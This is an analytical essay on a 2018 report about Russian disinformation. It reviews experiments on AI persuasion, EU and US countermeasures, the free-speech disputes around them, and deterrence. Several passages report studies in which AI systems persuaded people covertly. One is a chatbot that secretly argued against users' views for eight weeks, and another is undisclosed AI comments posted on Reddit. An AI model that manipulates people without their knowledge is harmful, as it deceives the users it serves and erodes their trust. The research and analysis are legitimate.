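AI is most persuasive when it can argue with someone at length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared it with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they did better against the AI. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI's effect was 4.6 points larger. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

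Polyakova and Boyer were right that AI would outdo human persuaders. They expected it to win by reading people's emotions, but in the political arguments it seems to have won by giving more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Claims helped persuade people whether or not they were accurate, and people were largely unable to tell the difference.

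Other experiments had similar results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinion, which is closer to the kind of effect the German example assumes.

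Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the contest with the debaters. Outside a study, persuaders have to get people's attention first, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers the hard part. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. By comparison, the IRA spent three cents for each possible view of a post.

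In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some of their 3,160 participants use a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

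Part of this gap may be due to limited exposure, since most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. But covert propagandists have the same problem. Polyakova and Boyer forecast covert messages that people come across while doing other things, and such messages seem much less persuasive than an argument someone has agreed to hear.

A University of Zurich experiment complicates this distinction. In 2024 and 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They reported in a draft paper that the AI succeeded three to six times as often as human commenters. Comments tailored to a user's inferred age, politics and other traits did barely better than generic ones. The researchers dropped plans to publish after users protested that nobody had asked for their consent. They had hidden the AI's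 identity, as Polyakova and Boyer had predicted propagandists would, but its arguments were public and addressed to people who had invited them. A Russian operator could do the same, but only where people invite such arguments.

In the LessWrong forum post *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This fits the leaked Doppelgänger files, in which Lyndell saw more failures than successes. The argument is fair, but a covert campaign that worked well might be hard to see.

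### What could the experiments be missing?

A defender of the report could say that studies should measure division and distrust instead of opinion. Polyakova and Boyer include division and distrust among Russia's aims, and both could grow while everyone's views on policy stayed the same. Eady and colleagues looked for polarisation and did not find it, so the evidence on division is against the report so far.

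There is better evidence for distrust than for persuasion. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed a fake video of Barack Obama to people in a British sample of 2,005. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. Polyakova and Boyer had predicted this loss of trust. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. If so, citing figures such as 150 million people reached for $100,000 helped Moscow slightly.

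A small shift in votes can decide a close election. Donald Trump won in 2016 by about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, out of some 14 million. If 39,000 people had switched, under 0.3 percent, he would have lost, and a survey of 1,500 people cannot detect a shift that small. So nobody can rule out that the IRA changed the result, but the same could be said of almost anything else in the campaign. In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues more fully that Russia probably did change it, but much of her argument relies on news coverage of the hacked emails, which did not depend on micro-targeting.

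Small effects might add up over years. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a false headline once made people somewhat more likely to believe it a week later, which gives the "firehose of falsehood" some basis in psychology. But persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Repeated contact might sustain the effect, but in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert persuasion had very little cumulative effect. None of the studies cited here tested the forecast directly by following people through years of covert, personally targeted posts.

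## What did the report recommend, and what became of it?

Polyakova and Boyer wanted governments and technology companies to start work immediately on information sharing, security, transparency and research. They also proposed developing a longer-term strategy to deter political warfare. The EU has since passed laws that address many of the same issues. The United States set up several offices to do this work, but closed or shrank nearly all of them in 2024 and 2025.

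### The advice

Polyakova and Boyer's most specific proposal was an early warning system. A company such as Facebook that found a disinformation campaign on its service would tell a designated contact in the intelligence agencies, who would pass the warning on. Companies would take part voluntarily, though the paper added that legislators could make it compulsory. Polyakova and Boyer also wanted NATO, the EU and the United States to set up a joint unit on disinformation, and an annual forum in Brussels "under the auspices of the Council of Europe". The mention of the Council of Europe is probably a slip, since it is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg and Russia was a member in 2018.

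Polyakova and Boyer asked governments to audit the security of their networks immediately and publish an unclassified version of the results. They wanted technology companies to build tools to find fake accounts, check who was buying advertisements, and rank known propaganda lower in feeds and search results, since warning labels had not stopped people from clicking. They also proposed a code of conduct to limit the personal data available to advertisers and a law requiring data brokers to let people see and correct their files. They wanted research money to go to AI tools for detecting automated propaganda and to studies of why people find false stories appealing.

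Deterrence depends on the attacker knowing what penalty an act will bring and believing that the other side will impose it. Polyakova and Boyer thought President Obama's response to the 2016 operation, which included sanctions and the expulsion of 35 diplomats, was too small for the attack. They wanted governments to state clear consequences for specific acts, repeat them privately through intelligence channels, and run more covert operations to find adversaries' weak points. But they give no example of an act and its penalty, which is the hard part, because nobody would believe a threat of severe retaliation for a fake news site, and a visa ban wouldn't worry the Kremlin.

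### Europe passes laws

The EU published four policy documents on disinformation between April and December 2018. Polyakova and Daniel Fried, a retired American ambassador, called this impressive in *Democratic defense against disinformation 2.0* (2019), a progress report for the Atlantic Council. The documents resemble the Brookings advice, but there is no evidence that the advice led to them. Polyakova and Fried say only that European measures "parallel" some suggestions in an earlier paper of their own. They attribute the EU's urgency partly to the European elections of May 2019 and to Russian lies about the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

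The EU launched its Rapid Alert System in March 2019. It sounds like the early warning system in the report, but it connects EU institutions with member governments rather than companies with intelligence agencies. In early April, Polyakova and Fried found that it "appeared to exist mostly on paper". Two years later, the European Court of Auditors reported that governments had exchanged information through it but had not yet used it to issue an alert.

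Facebook, Google and Twitter accepted the EU's code of practice on disinformation in October 2018, but its promises were vague, and it did not require them to rank known deceptive sites lower. The European Commission oversaw a stronger version in 2022, and Twitter, under Elon Musk, left it in 2023. Since July 2025 the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Joining the code is still voluntary, but the Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers.

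The Act also bans advertisements targeted by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their political opinions or religion. A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires labels showing who paid and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. These rules are close to what Polyakova and Boyer proposed, although there is little evidence that micro-targeting makes advertisements much more persuasive.

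Checking advertisers has proved harder than writing rules about them. In July 2023 the EU imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency, which runs the Doppelgänger campaign. Researchers at Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics found that the agency placed more than 8,000 political advertisements on Facebook after the sanctions, which earned Meta about $338,000.

The EU went further than the report advised when it banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Polyakova and Fried had wanted companies to rank such outlets lower but leave them available. The Commission's newest plan, the European Democracy Shield of November 2025, is milder. It proposes a centre where member states can voluntarily pool their expertise, and a European network of fact-checkers, something the EU had already promised in 2018.

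The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, has let Europeans see and correct the data that brokers hold on them since May 2018. Americans still have no general federal right of this kind, though California has given one to its residents. In 2024 Congress barred brokers from selling sensitive data on Americans to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which more directly addresses the danger the report described.

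### The United States builds offices and closes them

Some of the American work was under way before the report came out. The FBI had set up its Foreign Influence Task Force in October 2017, with a remit that included talking to technology companies. President Trump had ordered a review of federal computer security that May, and the results, published in May 2018, put 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk. (Russian intelligence still got into at least nine of them in 2020, through software made by a company called SolarWinds.)

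In March 2020, Polyakova (2020) testified to the Senate about the Global Engagement Center, a State Department unit for countering foreign propaganda abroad. She gave a fairly gloomy account of progress on her own advice. The Pentagon and the State Department had argued over the Center's funding, and its Russia team had only become properly operational in the summer of 2019. The Center had no authority over disinformation inside the United States, where the Department of Homeland Security concentrated on protecting election equipment. No senior official was responsible for the whole problem, and she wanted an under secretary to take charge. In answer to a senator, Polyakova called the Center "a good start" and said she was "between concerned and alarmed".

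She also disclosed that CEPA, which she had recently joined, was receiving money through the Center for a two-year project against Russian disinformation in Central and Eastern Europe. The agreement dated from February 2019, when she was still at Brookings. This gave her an interest in the Center's funding when she went on to recommend steady funding for it and more grants to local groups, though her criticisms of the Center suggest that the money did not silence her. The Center's budget was small, about $62 million in 2020, when by her estimate Russia was spending about $300 million a year on RT alone.

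Congress let the Center's authority lapse in December 2024. The State Department moved what was left into a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, froze its election work that year, according to CNN (2026), and specialists resigned.

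That left the Foreign Malign Influence Center at ODNI, which described itself in ODNI's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* as the government's primary organisation for bringing together intelligence on foreign influence. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would shrink the center and move its functions elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research and advocacy group, called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* puts the saving at $7 million a year or more, around 1 percent of what Gabbard expected to save overall.

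ODNI assigned two officials to coordinate intelligence on election threats for the 2026 midterms, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). ODNI's annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade. CISA had run a war room with state and local officials at every federal election since 2018. But the day before the vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reported that the agency would be largely absent. Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs.

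The intelligence agencies evidently kept watching, since members of Congress had read a classified report on Russia's use of AI in the campaign. The government's communication with states, industry and the public suffered more. In October 2024, a day after a fake video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania began to spread, ODNI, the FBI and CISA publicly blamed Russia. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened, and in 2026 the public learned about Russian fakes mainly from companies, academics and volunteers. Polyakova and Boyer did want civil society at the centre of the response, but they expected government to support groups such as university labs, which can't intercept Russian communications themselves.

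### The free-speech objection

The Trump administration says it made these cuts because the offices were redundant and officials had used them to censor Americans. ODNI cites as an example the New York Post's October 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story for two days, and Facebook limited its spread. ODNI claims that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's predecessor coordinated with the companies on their responses, but its fact sheet includes no evidence of this.

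Even without that claim, the episode complicates the case for an early warning system. The FBI had been telling companies to expect a Russian leak of hacked material. The laptop story looked like such a leak when it appeared, but the laptop was real and nobody has shown that Russia was involved. The warnings were reasonable given what had happened in 2016, but they helped suppress a genuine news story just before an election.

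The legal objection is broader. The First Amendment restrains the government and leaves companies free to remove what they like. But a company may take a polite request as a threat when the official making it can investigate or regulate the company. The 2018 report's scheme has a little of this problem, because it calls for voluntary cooperation and then immediately mentions compulsion. Limiting the work to foreign propaganda doesn't fully solve the problem. Polyakova told the Senate that foreign and domestic activity on social media had become almost impossible to tell apart. If so, officials who target foreign accounts will sometimes target Americans by mistake.

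Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users took this argument to court, and in 2023 a federal judge barred much of the government from pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. That autumn, Meta said federal agencies had stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference. In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the order 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the White House had coerced Facebook.

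Defenders of the Foreign Malign Influence Center reply in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that Gabbard confuses exposing foreign operations with censoring Americans. They point to the regular public updates the center issued with the FBI and CISA in 2024. This is a good answer about public statements, since announcing that Russia made a video doesn't take down anyone's post, but a weaker one about private contact with platforms. The government could have kept the public warnings and either published or ended the private ones, but it cut both.

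The Global Engagement Center was easier to attack. It had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that also rated American news sites so that advertisers could avoid those with the worst ratings. The State Department said the grant was for work abroad, but that understandably did not satisfy conservative outlets with poor ratings. Polyakova and Fried had expected a similar fight over who would define disinformation if the United States built its own alert system, and had suggested an independent board with members confirmed by the Senate. The Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022 without that protection and suspended it three weeks later.

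By the end of 2025 the disagreement had spread to relations with Europe, although the 2018 report had assumed that Washington and Brussels would be on the same side. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and the head of the Global Disinformation Index.

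### Would threats have stopped Moscow?

The report's main evidence for deterrence comes from Germany. Data stolen from its parliament in 2015 was not leaked before the 2017 election, and Polyakova and Boyer think warnings from the domestic intelligence chief and Chancellor Merkel were probably part of the reason.

Perhaps it was, but there are many other explanations. The files may have been dull. Merkel was well ahead in the polls, so a leak was unlikely to remove her and might have made her angrier. The leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails in May had not stopped him from winning. Spies also steal a lot that they never publish.

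The absence of a leak is only weak evidence that warnings work. Let p be the probability that Moscow would have leaked the files without a warning. The chance of seeing no leak is 1 if warnings always work and 1 − p if they never work, so seeing no leak multiplies the odds in favour of warnings by 1/(1 − p). That factor is about 1.4 if p was 30 percent and 2 if p was 50 percent. In France, the foreign minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, told parliament in February 2017 that the country would accept no interference from Russia or anyone else, but the Macron leak still happened.

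Later American actions went beyond warnings. According to Polyakova and Fried, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, reportedly sent messages to individual Russian operatives before the 2018 midterms, showing that it knew who they were. The Washington Post reported that it also cut the Internet Research Agency's internet access on election day. People linked to the agency were still running the Peace Data website in 2020, and American intelligence agencies concluded that Putin had authorised operations against Joe Biden that year. They did not see persistent attempts to break into election systems like those in 2016. Deterrence might explain the change, or the systems might have become harder to break into.

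Sanctions have a similar record. An executive order of September 2018 came closest to spelling out the consequences of a specific act, by providing for sanctions on anyone found to have interfered in an American election. The Treasury used it in 2020 against Andrii Derkach, the Ukrainian politician who leaked Biden's calls. Four years later he became a senator in Russia. In 2024 the United States put its own sanctions on the Social Design Agency and seized 32 web domains used by Doppelgänger, which was still posting in October 2026. Germany, which the report had presented as a success, accused Russia of interfering in its 2025 election through Storm-1516, the network that later targeted the American midterms.

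The penalties may still have had some effect, since Russia might have done more without them. Polyakova and Boyer could also say that nobody tried their strategy properly, because most of the penalties came afterwards and the Kremlin could not have known in advance what they would be. In her 2019 testimony to the House of Representatives, *US efforts to counter Russian disinformation and malign influence*, Polyakova said Russia had faced "few consequences", and she repeated the phrase to the Senate in 2020. Still, the record gives little reason to think that slightly clearer threats would have stopped operations that cost so little and whose organisers hardly mind being caught.

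### Detectors and covert operations

Polyakova and Boyer ask companies to build better AI detectors, but they also predict that fakes may soon be impossible to spot. If that prediction is right, the detectors will fail too.

Even a perfect fake video needs accounts to spread it, so detection can target those accounts and their behavior instead of the video itself. Alethea caught Doppelgänger in 2026 from the timing of posts and accounts created in bulk. Polyakova and Fried came closer to this approach in 2019, when they argued that removing fake accounts was probably more effective than policing content. The 2018 report recommends both kinds of detection without indicating which is likely to last, so a company that followed it could easily have spent its money on the less durable kind.

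The other difficulty is that Polyakova and Boyer want more covert operations but reject "fighting propaganda with propaganda". Strictly speaking, these are compatible, since looking for weak points is spying, not propaganda. But finding an adversary's weak points deters it only if it expects someone to exploit them, and the report doesn't explain how a democracy should do so. Breaking into a troll farm's servers would be consistent with the report's principles, but leaking a Russian official's private emails would look a lot like Russia's hacking and leaking of Democrats' emails.

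This can go badly, as a Pentagon campaign against China's Covid vaccine showed. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had used at least 300 fake Twitter accounts to turn Filipinos against the vaccine, partly in retaliation for Chinese claims that the United States had started the pandemic. The campaign began in 2020, when the Philippines expected no other vaccine soon. It may not have worked as propaganda. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied other covert pro-Western accounts in 2022 and found that most of their posts had drawn no more than a handful of likes or shares.
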